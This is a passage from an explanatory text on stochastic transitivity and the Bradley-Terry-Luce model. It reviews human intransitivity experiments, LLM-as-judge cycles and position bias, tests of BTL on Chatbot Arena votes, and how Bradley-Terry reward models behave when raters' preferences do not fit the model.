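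Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices already tended to follow this pattern. In each of five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs four times, for 20 choices per pair. He mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember.

His first participant shows the pattern clearly:

| Pair | Choices of the gamble with the larger prize |
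|---|---|
| a or b | 15 of 20 |
| b or c | 17 of 20 |
| c or d | 16 of 20 |
| d or e | 17 of 20 |
| a or e | 3 of 20 |

Based on the first four rows, BTL would predict that this participant chooses a over e 99.7 percent of the time, but the participant did so 15 percent of the time.

Six of the eight participants violated WST in their observed choices, always in the direction that Tversky had predicted. His significance test rejected WST for five of them. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly but, when asked, said he did not think it might lead to intransitive choices. After hearing what transitivity meant, the participants were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

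The effect depended on how much the gambles differed in chance of winning and in prize. Of 36 new students, 13 met Tversky's criterion for intransitivity with the original gambles. Only six did when he made the differences in chance larger, and eight did when he made the differences in prize smaller.

### One significant violation or five?

Tversky compared the best fit under WST with the best unrestricted fit and looked up the resulting statistic in a chi-square table. But WST is a set of inequalities. When the observed choices violate them, the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what WST allows, where the statistic does not generally follow a chi-square distribution. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) reanalysed the data with the appropriate distribution and found only one significant violation. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, few people noticed this result, and 110 studies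 published after 1985 still credited Tversky with demonstrating violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reanalyzed the data using a Bayesian method that compares how well several models explain the choices. Tversky's model did better than the others, reversing the conclusion Iverson had reached with Falmagne twenty years earlier. Regenwetter and colleagues replied that the comparison did not include a linear-order mixture model, in which a person's ranking can change between answers.

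They tested that mixture on Tversky's eight participants. The first violates WST by a wide margin but comes close to satisfying the mixture's constraints. This participant chose a over d in 45 percent of trials and d over e in 85 percent, so the triangle inequality requires a to be chosen over e in at least 30 percent, or six of 20 trials. It was chosen in three. Random variation could easily produce such a shortfall, and the test over all the pairs gave a p-value of 0.34. Six of the eight participants fell outside the range that the mixture allows, but the violation was statistically significant for only one.

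Regenwetter and colleagues also collected 107 data sets in which many people had compared the same options. Twelve lay outside the linear-order mixture, four of them significantly. At a 5 percent significance level, about five significant violations by chance would not be surprising even if every data set came from a population of people with consistent rankings. But Regenwetter and colleagues gave these results little weight because some of the studies had let people revise earlier answers or had asked related questions without decoys in between.

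A good fit to pooled data is also weak evidence about individuals. If 10 percent of people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest were spread evenly over the six possible rankings, each of those three preferences would have a pooled probability of 0.55. The probabilities sum to 1.65, well below the limit of 2 for a population in which everyone ranks the options, so a mixture of rankings would fit the pooled data perfectly.

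Regenwetter and colleagues tested individuals by repeating Tversky's experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected for intransitivity. The students chose between gambles from three sets. The first set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, the second gave all gambles the same expected winnings, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches or film rentals. Each set had ten pairs of gambles, and each student chose 20 times from each pair. Of the 54 resulting data sets, 36 fit the mixture perfectly, and only two of the other 18 deviated from it significantly.

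Regenwetter and colleagues note that chance alone would produce more than two significant results. But both results came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01 in both cash sets, so chance is a less convincing explanation than it would be for two unrelated results.

To check the power of their test, they simulated choices from 1,000 tables drawn at random from outside the mixture, and the test rejected the mixture in 76.6 percent of cases. Most such tables are far from the boundary, so this rate is a weaker guide to how well the test detects people who are only occasionally intransitive. The second adviser in their story, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, violates the triangle inequality by 0.1. With 20 answers per pair, the estimate of that violation would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 from sampling error alone, so the test would usually miss it.

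A pass-or-fail test also doesn't show differences among those who pass or among those who fail. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) therefore uses the choices of Tversky's eight participants and the 18 students in the replication to compare how rational each person is. By its measure, nine of the 26 are maximally rational.

### Are repeated choices independent?

The tests above treat a person's 20 answers about a pair as independent draws. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected in 2011 that Regenwetter and colleagues had assumed this independence without testing it. He also argued that choice proportions can lead to the wrong conclusion about transitivity, because they discard information about which answers occurred together.

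For example, suppose the adviser with the three meeting places has a colleague who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A on two days out of three, and has the reverse preferences on the third. The adviser and the colleague have the same choice probabilities, so no test based on those probabilities can tell them apart. But if the student asked each of them all three questions on the same day, only the colleague's answers would form a cycle.

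Birnbaum's alternative is the *true-and-error model*. A person has one true pattern of preferences during a session, which may be transitive or cyclic, and answers each question wrongly with some probability below one half. The probability of an observed pattern is then

P(observed pattern) = Σ p(true pattern) · (probability of the errors that turn the true pattern into the observed one)

where the sum runs over all possible true patterns. The experimenter asks each question twice in the session to estimate the error rates. Someone with an error rate of e gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 18 percent of repeated answers differ, the error rate is 10 percent.

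Asking each question twice also helps separate errors from cyclic preferences. If the error rate is 10 percent on every question, someone with the ranking A, B, C answers A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 percent. The chance of giving that pattern both times is less than 1 percent. Someone who really has the cyclic preference gives it both times with probability 0.9⁶, or 53 percent.

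Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, applied the model to three gambles that seemed likely to produce a cycle:

| Gamble | Prizes and chances |
|---|---|
| Best | $96 (90%), $14 (5%), $12 (5%) |
| Middle | $96 (90%), $12 (10%) |
| Worst | $96 (85%), $90 (5%), $12 (10%) |

The best gamble is at least as good as the middle one whichever ticket comes up, and the middle one is at least as good as the worst. Yet in earlier experiments, about 70 percent of undergraduates chose the worst gamble over the best. If people preferred the better gamble in the two simpler comparisons but still preferred the worst to the best, their preferences would form a cycle. Participants in the later study again often chose the worst gamble over the best, but according to the model, very few of them, if any, had cyclic preferences.

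The study also supported Birnbaum's objection. Participants chose the worse gamble less often as the experiment went on, and their answers were not independent. Both findings contradict the assumption that every answer is an independent draw from the same distribution.

Regenwetter and his colleagues defended the assumption in papers of 2011 and 2013. In their own experiment, they tried to make it realistic by placing other gambles between trials and never repeating a pair within five trials from the same set. They also object that error models sometimes need very high error rates. In a 1993 study by Sopher and Gigliotti, the estimated rates exceeded 25 percent. If someone chooses each of two options about half the time, it is odd to call nearly half of those choices mistakes.

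Dependence between answers weakens the evidence both for and against weak stochastic transitivity (WST). If Tversky's participants had kept one ranking for a whole session, their 20 answers per pair would amount to only about five independent observations. Tests that assume 20 independent observations would then reject WST too easily, and five are too few to establish that someone satisfies it.

### Response times

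Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around the paradox behind Efron's dice, in which each option in a cycle is more likely than not to yield more than the next. They tested both WST and the triangle inequality and found evidence of intransitive preferences. Birnbaum replied in 2020 and 2023 that changes in people's rankings, combined with errors, could explain the choices.

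*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to try to resolve whether majority cycles come from noise or from nontransitive preferences. Many experiments have found that people are slower and less consistent when a choice is close. If noise caused the cycles, at least one choice in a typical cycle should therefore be slow. A cycle made entirely of quick choices suggests that the person had a clear preference in each one.

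They applied this reasoning to choices between lotteries from two earlier studies, counting a choice as fast if the person's average time for that pair was below the person's own median:

| Average per participant | Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015) | Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles | 95 | 306 |
| Cycles violating WST | 19.5 | 47.2 |
| Violations with only fast choices | 10.6 | 42.6 |

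Just over half of the violations in the 2015 data and 90 percent of those in the 2010 data involved only fast choices. These counts use the observed majorities and don't allow for sampling error. Speed alone also doesn't rule out changing rankings. The adviser with the three meeting places might answer quickly every day, because she knows where she is teaching, and still produce a majority cycle.

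Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore developed a stricter method, which combines response times with choice frequencies to identify the preference behind each pair. They conclude that intransitive preferences cause a substantial share of the violations, and that no combination of transitive preferences and noise could produce this share, even if the preferences change at random. This would be the strongest evidence yet for cyclic preferences in individuals. However, the method assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, so it could give the wrong result for someone who answers quickly for another reason.

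The most common cycles resemble the one that Tversky designed, but run in the opposite direction. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then returned to the first gamble by accepting a much worse chance of a much larger prize. In both cases, a series of small trade-offs led people to a gamble that they rejected when comparing it directly with the first.

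### Which condition do the data support?

Violations of SST rule out BTL, Thurstone's Case V and every other Fechner model as general descriptions of human choice. The violations occur when some options are much more alike than others, or when people disagree more about some differences than about others. But BTL may still be a good approximation for options that differ in roughly the same ways.

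Support for the weaker conditions is harder to obtain, because most tests assume transitivity unless the data contradict it. An experiment with too few answers will therefore find no violation even if there is one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) offers a test meant to confirm WST, but confirming it takes a lot of data when options are close. If P(a, b) is 0.55, an experimenter needs about 400 independent answers before the gap from 0.5 is twice the standard error, whereas Tversky collected 20 per pair.

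A 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues concluded that people often satisfy WST and MST, with a few exceptions, but frequently violate SST. The evidence that people satisfy MST, and not just WST, is weaker than this suggests. In the rectangle and lottery data, people split evenly on one of the three pairs, so both conditions set the same lower limit of one half. Only the snack food and frog call data test MST's additional requirement, and they satisfy it by 3 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

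MST is still the best-supported condition when options vary in similarity but a single ranking describes the majority choices. It explains why a small improvement can decide the choice between similar options but hardly affect the choice between dissimilar ones. Tversky's gambles are the clearest exception. His first participant chose the larger prize at least 75 percent of the time at every step from a to e, so MST would require him to choose a over e at least 75 percent of the time as well.

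For pooled choices, even weak stochastic transitivity (WST) may fail when people's priorities differ. Most of the 107 data sets that Regenwetter and colleagues examined are compatible with a population of consistent rankings, but such a population can have majority cycles. A researcher therefore has to check a group's majorities for cycles before assuming WST.

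## Do comparisons of AI outputs satisfy them?

Researchers can hardly test Bradley-Terry-Luce or stochastic transitivity with the data that developers collect to train reward models. Each pair has only one label, which is too few to estimate any single P(a, b) reliably. Most responses appear in only one pair, so the data rarely contain three responses that raters have compared with one another. Adding prompts doesn't help, because each prompt has its own responses.

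When several raters see the same pair, a developer can measure how often they agree. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability P(a, b)² + P(b, a)². If raters split 80 to 20 on every pair, two of them would agree 68 percent of the time. The rate would be the same if raters were unanimous on 36 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Agreement rates describe pairs one at a time, so they can't show whether the majority preferences form a ranking or a cycle.

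### What would test the conditions

Transitivity can be tested directly by having many people compare each pair among three responses to the same prompt. If the true probability of preferring the more popular response is 0.6 in each pair, each pair needs about 100 answers for the majority's share to be two standard errors above one half. That is about 300 answers for one triple, and estimating how common majority cycles are would require many triples.

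A cheaper design asks about each of the three pairs only once, but for thousands of prompts. If the answers are independent and MST holds, at most a quarter of such triples should be cyclic on average, so a higher rate would refute MST for at least some prompts. A lower rate would be only weak evidence for MST, since the average could be low even if a few prompts had strong cycles.

Developers can test whether scores are adequate even when each pair of responses has only one label. They train two networks on the same comparisons. One gives each response a score, and the other reads both responses together and outputs the probability that a rater prefers the first. The second network can represent cycles because its outputs for different pairs don't constrain each other. If it predicts held-out labels better, scores may be missing something about the raters.

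The result depends on how the developer measures success. If the majority relation is a ranking, scores in that order achieve the best possible accuracy (the share of labels predicted correctly), even when BTL gets every margin wrong. The log loss used in training, however, penalizes wrong margins. In the running example, if P(A, C) is really 0.7 and a model predicts 0.857, its average loss on that pair is 0.692, compared with 0.611 for predicting 0.7 and 0.693 for predicting 0.5.

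The result is also ambiguous if the pair-reading network predicts better. Reading two responses side by side can make a factual error easier to detect, which would improve the network's predictions even if the raters' preferences followed BTL exactly.

### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Such a judge is easier to test than people are because it assigns a probability to each possible answer, so an experimenter can estimate P(a, b) from a few runs instead of hundreds of votes.

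Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles using AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks AI systems by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of one fixed baseline system. This star design contains no cycles, so they added comparisons between the other systems. Their judges were GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. For each prompt, the judge compared three systems' responses in all three pairs. Xu and colleagues ran every comparison with the responses in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probabilities.

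The table shows the percentage of prompts on which these averages were non-transitive, for example because the judge favoured A over B, B over C and C over A:

| Strength of the three systems | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98 | 21.37 |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96 | 22.48 |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 3.98 | 22.86 |
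| A close to B, B close to C | 8.45 | 20.87 |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles on 25 percent of prompts, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more transitive than chance. The main reason was position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. On more than 96 percent of prompts, swapping the order of the two responses reversed at least one of this judge's three preferences. If a judge gives a response a 0.90 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second, the average is 0.51. That counts as a preference although the judge has barely distinguished the two texts, and three such near-ties can easily form a cycle.

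GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were also more common when the order of the responses affected its answers, and when the systems were close in strength. But some cycles occurred on prompts where all three preferences stayed the same in both orders, so position bias cannot explain them. They are the best evidence that a model judge can violate WST. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the responses are similar in quality, though they did not identify the criteria.

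Xu and colleagues also measured what they call soft non-transitivity. For each pair, they calculated the probability that BTL implies from the other two pairs, and how far the judge's probability was from it. This tests BTL's product rule, so a transitive table can still score badly. In the running example with P(A, C) at 0.7, the majority relation ranks A above B above C, but the other two pairs imply that P(A, B) is 0.37 instead of 0.6. The measure is zero when BTL fits exactly. It was between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

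Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over both orders of each pair produced 17 to 44 percent fewer non-transitive cases than showing each pair in one random order. Changing the instructions helped much less. A checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and allowing ties increased both position bias and cycles. *ELSPR* (2025), which studies what makes model judges non-transitive, also describes the gains from such prompts as limited.

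### Human raters

These rates cannot substitute for human rates. A person and a language model may both favour the first response they read, but there is no evidence that they do so equally often or find the same pairs closely matched. Xu and colleagues mention cycles in human preferences only as a possible limit on how well model judges can agree with people.

Papers that propose alternatives to BTL often state that human preferences are cyclic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, support the claim by citing earlier work, including Tversky's 1969 paper on gambles. Their own experiments include a form of held-out contest. They give each response a score r and a list of numbers v, and model the log-odds for a pair as

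[r(a) − r(b)] + v(a)ᵀ W v(b)

where W is a table of numbers arranged so that swapping a and b changes the sign of the second term. Without that term, the formula is BTL. Their network processes each response separately, so the comparison with BTL avoids the advantage of reading two responses side by side. The gain on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, was small, at 1.23 percent in the example they highlight. A more flexible formula could produce a gain of that size without any majority cycles among raters.

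Tversky and Regenwetter had people judge the same triples of gambles many times. Comparable evidence is missing for AI responses, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues provide it. An experiment to collect it would also need to show each pair in both orders and include triples with clear differences in quality, because near-ties and position bias easily produce apparent cycles.

Until then, the snack food and lottery results are a reason to expect comparisons of AI responses to violate SST too. It is harder to guess whether majorities of raters also violate WST.

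### Whole systems

Leaderboards compare systems instead of single responses, so the votes for one pair come from many prompts. This makes it possible to estimate P(a, b), but the probability is then an average over prompts. If three systems rank differently on coding, essays and mathematics, they can form a majority cycle like the one in Condorcet's example, even though the ranking on every prompt is consistent. Averaging can also hide cycles that occur on only a few prompts.

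Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 systems and found no cycles in overall win rates among any three of them when each pair was shown in both orders. A few cycles appeared when each pair was shown in a single random order. They think cycles were rare because the transitive prompts outweighed the small share of non-transitive ones.

BTL fits the models' ranking better than their win rates. The judge rated GPT-4-Turbo's own responses even with GPT-4o's, and it preferred GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68 percent of the time. BTL then implies that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but its actual win rate was 72 percent.

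Small discrepancies like this matter when a leaderboard uses one baseline. Under strict stochastic transitivity, every baseline would put the systems in the same order. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn, and only 20 percent of systems kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two of these rankings gave 61 percent of systems the same rank. Some of this instability could be sampling error, since systems of nearly equal strength can swap places when a few verdicts change.

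Fitting BTL scores to all the comparisons gave a ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the responses. With a correction for response length, the rank correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964. Chatbot Arena also ranks systems with Elo scores, so this agreement shows that the two sets of scores put the systems in a similar order, not that either set predicts the probabilities correctly.

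Competitive games show the same difference between ranking and margins. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel reported in 2023 that the order of players in real games is mostly transitive, as WST requires, but that score differences don't add up as BTL's product rule requires.

For some games, changing the link would not fix the failure. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, fitted a model that doesn't assume transitivity to professional matches in *StarCraft II*, a strategy game where players choose between many types of unit and the best choice depends on the opponent's. In the version that predicted results best, more than 70 percent of triples of players violated a condition equivalent to SST. That is close to the 75 percent expected if the probabilities were drawn at random. However, the count includes tiny violations, and a triple can violate SST without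 forming a majority cycle. In one typical violation, a player does better against a strong opponent than against a weaker one because the strong opponent's style suits her.

### Formal tests of BTL

A formal test checks whether a table of votes departs from BTL by more than chance would explain. The null hypothesis is that some set of scores reproduces the choice probability of every compared pair. The alternative must specify a minimum departure, since no amount of data could distinguish a BTL table from one arbitrarily close to it. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops such a test, and *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to Thurstone's Case V and other links.

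For m options, the 2025 paper defines the distance from the model as

distance = (1/m) · √( Σ [P(a, b) − F(r(a) − r(b))]² )

where F is the link function, the sum covers every compared pair in both orders, and the scores r are the ones that make the distance smallest. If raters have compared every pair, the distance is roughly the model's typical error. A distance of 0.05 means that even the best scores miss the true probabilities by about five percentage points.

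The 2024 paper measures distance differently, with a random walk among the options. Imagine a token that sits on one option, draws an opponent at random, and moves to the opponent with the probability that the opponent wins. Under BTL, the token spends time on each option in proportion to its weight v. It therefore moves from a to b at a rate proportional to

v(a) · v(b) / (v(a) + v(b))

This is unchanged when a and b swap places, so the token moves from b to a as often as from a to b. If the table doesn't fit BTL, the flows between some pairs are unbalanced, and the size of the imbalance measures the misfit.

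To carry out the 2025 test, an analyst splits the votes for each pair in half, fits the scores to one half, and uses the other half to estimate the squared error for each pair. The squared error is P² − 2PF + F², where F is now the fitted probability. If a wins Z of k votes, then Z/k estimates P, and

Z(Z − 1) / [k(k − 1)]

estimates P² without bias. It is the chance that two different votes, drawn at random from the k, both went to a. With a single vote there are no two votes to draw, so the pair drops out of the calculation. Because half the votes go to fitting the scores, a pair needs at least three votes in the same order to count. The 2024 test needs two. Ordinary reward-model data would leave both tests with nothing to add up.

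Makur and Singh define the detection limit as the smallest distance at which some test's worst-case false alarm and miss rates add up to at most one half. When raters have compared every pair of m options k times and no probability is too close to 0 or 1, the limit is proportional to 1/√(mk). With the same number of options, halving the limit takes four times as many votes per pair. For a fixed total number of votes, the limit is lower with fewer options and more votes on each pair.

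The 2024 paper shows that it can be enough for raters to compare a random selection of pairs. The total number of votes needed grows in proportion to k · m · log m, which is also about what it takes to estimate the scores. But the test then applies only to the selected pairs.

A departure from BTL near the detection limit can still change a ranking. Makur and Singh constructed tables whose distance from BTL shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, yet BTL still ranks two options in the opposite order from their Borda scores. With a fixed number of votes per pair, the detection limit shrinks at the same rate.

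The theory does not give the constant in front of 1/√(mk), so analysts have to set the threshold for rejecting BTL by simulation. They generate many artificial datasets from BTL models, with the same number of votes per pair as the real data, and set the threshold at the test result that only 5 percent of them exceed. The 2024 paper also proposes a method based on the product rule, which searches the real votes for a cycle, such as b over a, c over b and a over c, and reverses those votes. Under BTL both directions are equally likely, so repeating this many times should leave the test result about as large as before.

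Makur and Singh applied the 2025 test to human votes from Chatbot Arena. They started with the five systems that appeared most often and added two at a time, up to 21. For each set, they split the votes at random many times and ran the test on each split. With few systems, about 10 percent of the results exceeded the threshold, not far above the 5 percent expected under BTL, but this rose to about 60 percent with 21 systems. They suggest that groups of about nine systems are small enough for the models to fit well.

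This is direct evidence from human votes that BTL fails for a large set of systems. It doesn't show that the fit gets worse as systems are added, because a larger set also contains more votes, which make the same misfit easier to detect. The 60 percent figure also isn't the probability that BTL is false, since all the splits reuse the same votes.

Thurstone's normal link produced a similar pattern, so the choice between the two usual links is probably not the problem. Position bias might explain the misfit. Makur and Singh kept track of which response appeared first, and both models require the same probability in either order, so a tendency to vote for the first response would count as misfit. Differences between voters or prompts could also contribute, because averaging tables that each fit BTL can produce a table that doesn't. Any of these could cause misfit without a majority cycle. To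 look for a cycle, an analyst would have to combine the votes from both orders and check the majorities among systems with enough votes on every pair.

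## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model learn when its assumptions fail?

A Bradley-Terry reward model produces scores even when no scores can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities. The scores are then a compromise between the pairs that depends on how often raters compared each one. This compromise is easiest to work out when raters have compared the same responses many times and the model can give each response any score.

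### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Suppose raters compared a with b n(a, b) times and chose a in a share P(a, b) of them. During training, every comparison that a won pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − σ(r(a) − r(b)), and every comparison that a lost pushes it down in proportion to σ(r(a) − r(b)). If σ stands for σ(r(a) − r(b)), the net push from all the comparisons with b is

n(a, b) · [P(a, b) · (1 − σ) − (1 − P(a, b)) · σ] = n(a, b) · [P(a, b) − σ]

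When the loss is at its lowest, the pushes on each score cancel out. For every option a, summing over its opponents b gives

Σ n(a, b) · σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ n(a, b) · P(a, b)

The right side is the number of comparisons that a won, and the left side is the number the model predicts. The fitted model therefore matches each option's total wins, even if its predictions for individual pairs are all wrong.

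If raters compared all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda score, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved. One way to see this is to give every option half a win for an imaginary comparison with itself. The predicted wins of an option with score t are then proportional to

h(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), summed over all options c

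The function h is the same for every option and increases with t, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. A penalty on large scores, which Siththaranjan and colleagues allow for, doesn't change the order.

In Condorcet's cycle, all three options have the same number of wins, so the fit gives them equal scores and predicts one half for every pair, just as least squares did. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as for a model that has learned nothing, whereas the true probabilities would give 0.637.

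The scores can differ even when there is a cycle. In the running example with P(A, C) at 0.4, A has 1.0 wins per round of comparisons, B has 1.2 and C has 0.8, so the fit ranks them B, A, C, as least squares does. This ranking contradicts two of the three majorities, while A, B, C would contradict only one.

### Reversing a majority

The fit can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle. With three options and equal sampling, B overtakes A when

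P(B, C) − P(A, C) > 2 · P(A, B) − 1

In other words, B's advantage over A in their comparisons with C is larger than A's margin of victory over B. In the running example, this happens when P(A, C) is below 0.6, which also violates MST. But satisfying MST does not always prevent it:

| Pair | Share of raters' choices | BTL fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| B over C | 0.95 | 0.81 |

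A beats B with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.60, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*. Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) holds because 0.60 is above 0.55. But in a round that compares each pair once, B averages 1.40 wins and A averages 1.15, because B beats C with probability 0.95. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.37 for B and −1.06 for C, so the model ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 59 percent of the time.

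Putting B above A worsens the prediction for that pair but improves the predictions for the other two pairs by more. Summed over the three pairs, the loss is 0.177 above the lowest possible value, compared with 0.200 for the best scores that don't put B above A. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia describe this as a trade-off in which the model fits a strong preference but overrides a majority on another pair.

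Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on where the probabilities come from. They could come from one rater who values A most but finds A and C hard to compare, as in a moderate utility model. The fit then gets her preferences wrong. But they could also come from a population with these rankings:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50% | A, B, C |
| 5% | A, C, B |
| 5% | B, A, C |
| 40% | B, C, A |

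Here 55 percent of people rank A first and 40 percent rank it last, while 95 percent rank B first or second. B is arguably the better compromise, even though it loses to A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda scores also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone with the ranking A, B, C claimed to prefer C to B, B's wins would fall from 1.40 to 0.90 and A would come first.

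SST rules out reversals when all pairs are sampled equally. If a beats b, then under SST a does at least as well as b against every other option, because SST is equivalent to weak substitutability. If the totals again include half a win for each option against itself, a also does better than b against a (one half, compared with P(b, a)) and against b (P(a, b), compared with one half). Option a therefore has more total wins than b and a higher score. If a and b are even, then under SST each does at least as well as the other against every option, so their scores are equal.

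Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, likewise observe that average wins follow the underlying order in every SST model. SST is sufficient for the fit to rank items correctly, but not necessary. The running example with P(A, C) at 0.7 violates SST, but A still has 1.3 wins and B 1.2, so the fit ranks them correctly. Rajkumar and Agarwal, in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, also proved that, with enough data, BTL fitting finds an optimal ranking whenever the probabilities meet a condition they call "low-noise". Some tables outside the BTL model satisfy this condition.

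### Which pairs raters compare

The guarantee from SST can fail if raters compare some pairs more often than others. Suppose all raters rank four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, but choose the better response in any pair with probability only 0.9. SST holds because none of these probabilities is below the minimum it requires. Suppose also that the developer collects comparisons only for A–D, B–C and C–D.

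These three pairs contain no loop, so scores can fit them exactly. A probability of 0.9 means a score difference of ln 9, or 2.197:

| Response | Fitted score |
|---|---|
| B | 4.394 |
| A | 2.197 |
| C | 2.197 |
| D | 0 |

The model predicts that A beats B 10 percent of the time, but the true rate is 90 percent. A was compared only with D, the worst response, so the model has no data showing that A would do just as well against better ones. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if an option has only one opponent and each sometimes wins, the fit always reproduces the option's observed win probability exactly.

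The wrong link function can cause the same problem. Suppose the better response won with probability 0.90 against the response one place below it in the ranking, 0.91 against the response two places below and 0.92 against the response three places below. A Fechner model would fit the full table, but a BTL model fitted to the same three pairs would still put B well above A.

Sampling doesn't have to be equal to be safe, though. Suppose a developer draws both responses independently from the same language model, which produces response a with probability q(a). The number of comparisons between a and b is then proportional to q(a) · q(b). In the condition for a's score, q(a) appears in every term and cancels out, so the fit ranks the options by

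Σ q(c) · P(a, c), summed over all options c

This is a Borda score that weights each opponent by how often the language model produces it. The proof for SST also works with these weights, so SST still rules out reversals. The guarantee can fail if the developer selects pairs another way, such as by keeping only pairs of responses that an earlier reward model scored similarly.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, find a similar reward for preferences that almost fit a single reward. They approximate these preferences by giving each response a reward equal to its average preference over a reference model's outputs.

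The scores therefore depend on which other responses the language model tends to produce. In the reversal example, B overtakes A once C makes up more than one eighth of the responses, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Adding near-copies of C has the same effect, because it increases their combined share. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can make the result robust to such copies.

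### Raters who differ

Pooling raters who each follow BTL can produce data that do not fit BTL and even contain a majority cycle. Suppose three equal groups of raters follow BTL, with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB and a gap of 4 points between neighbouring responses, so that each rater picks her favourite over her second choice 98 percent of the time. In the pooled data, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 65 percent of the time, and the fitted scores are all equal.

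Pooling also discards much of the information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 30 percent of raters score A above B by 6 points, and the other 70 percent score B above A by 1 point. A's average lead is 1.1 points, but raters choose A only 48.8 percent of the time, so the fitted model scores B slightly higher. The logistic curve is nearly flat at 6 points, so a stronger preference for A among the 30 percent would hardly change the result.

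Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information lower. This slightly improves the advice for most students but seriously harms those who need the grant.

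They tested their result on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number. Each of the others was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, so an option's expected value always equalled its number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores instead of the expected values. For example, option 0.9 wins only half of its comparisons, so it has the same Borda score as option 0.4.

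Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted model ranks options by expected value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option and the noise meets a mild condition. But they also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by expected value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training chatbots, raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each half and another on both. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

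| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves is a compromise between two standards, but this doesn't confirm the Borda result specifically, since many ways of combining the standards would give intermediate figures. The researchers also trained a model that predicts a range of values for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the share of harmful answers preferred from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

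### What pairs cannot reveal about a population

Pairwise choice probabilities are not enough for a developer to find the different groups of raters in the comparisons and give each its own reward. If half of a population ranks the options ABC and the other half CBA, every choice probability is one half. The same is true if all six rankings are equally common. No amount of anonymous pairwise data can distinguish these two populations, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of people in the second. Raheja and Pochhi cite a general result of this kind and conclude that developers need rankings of three or more responses.

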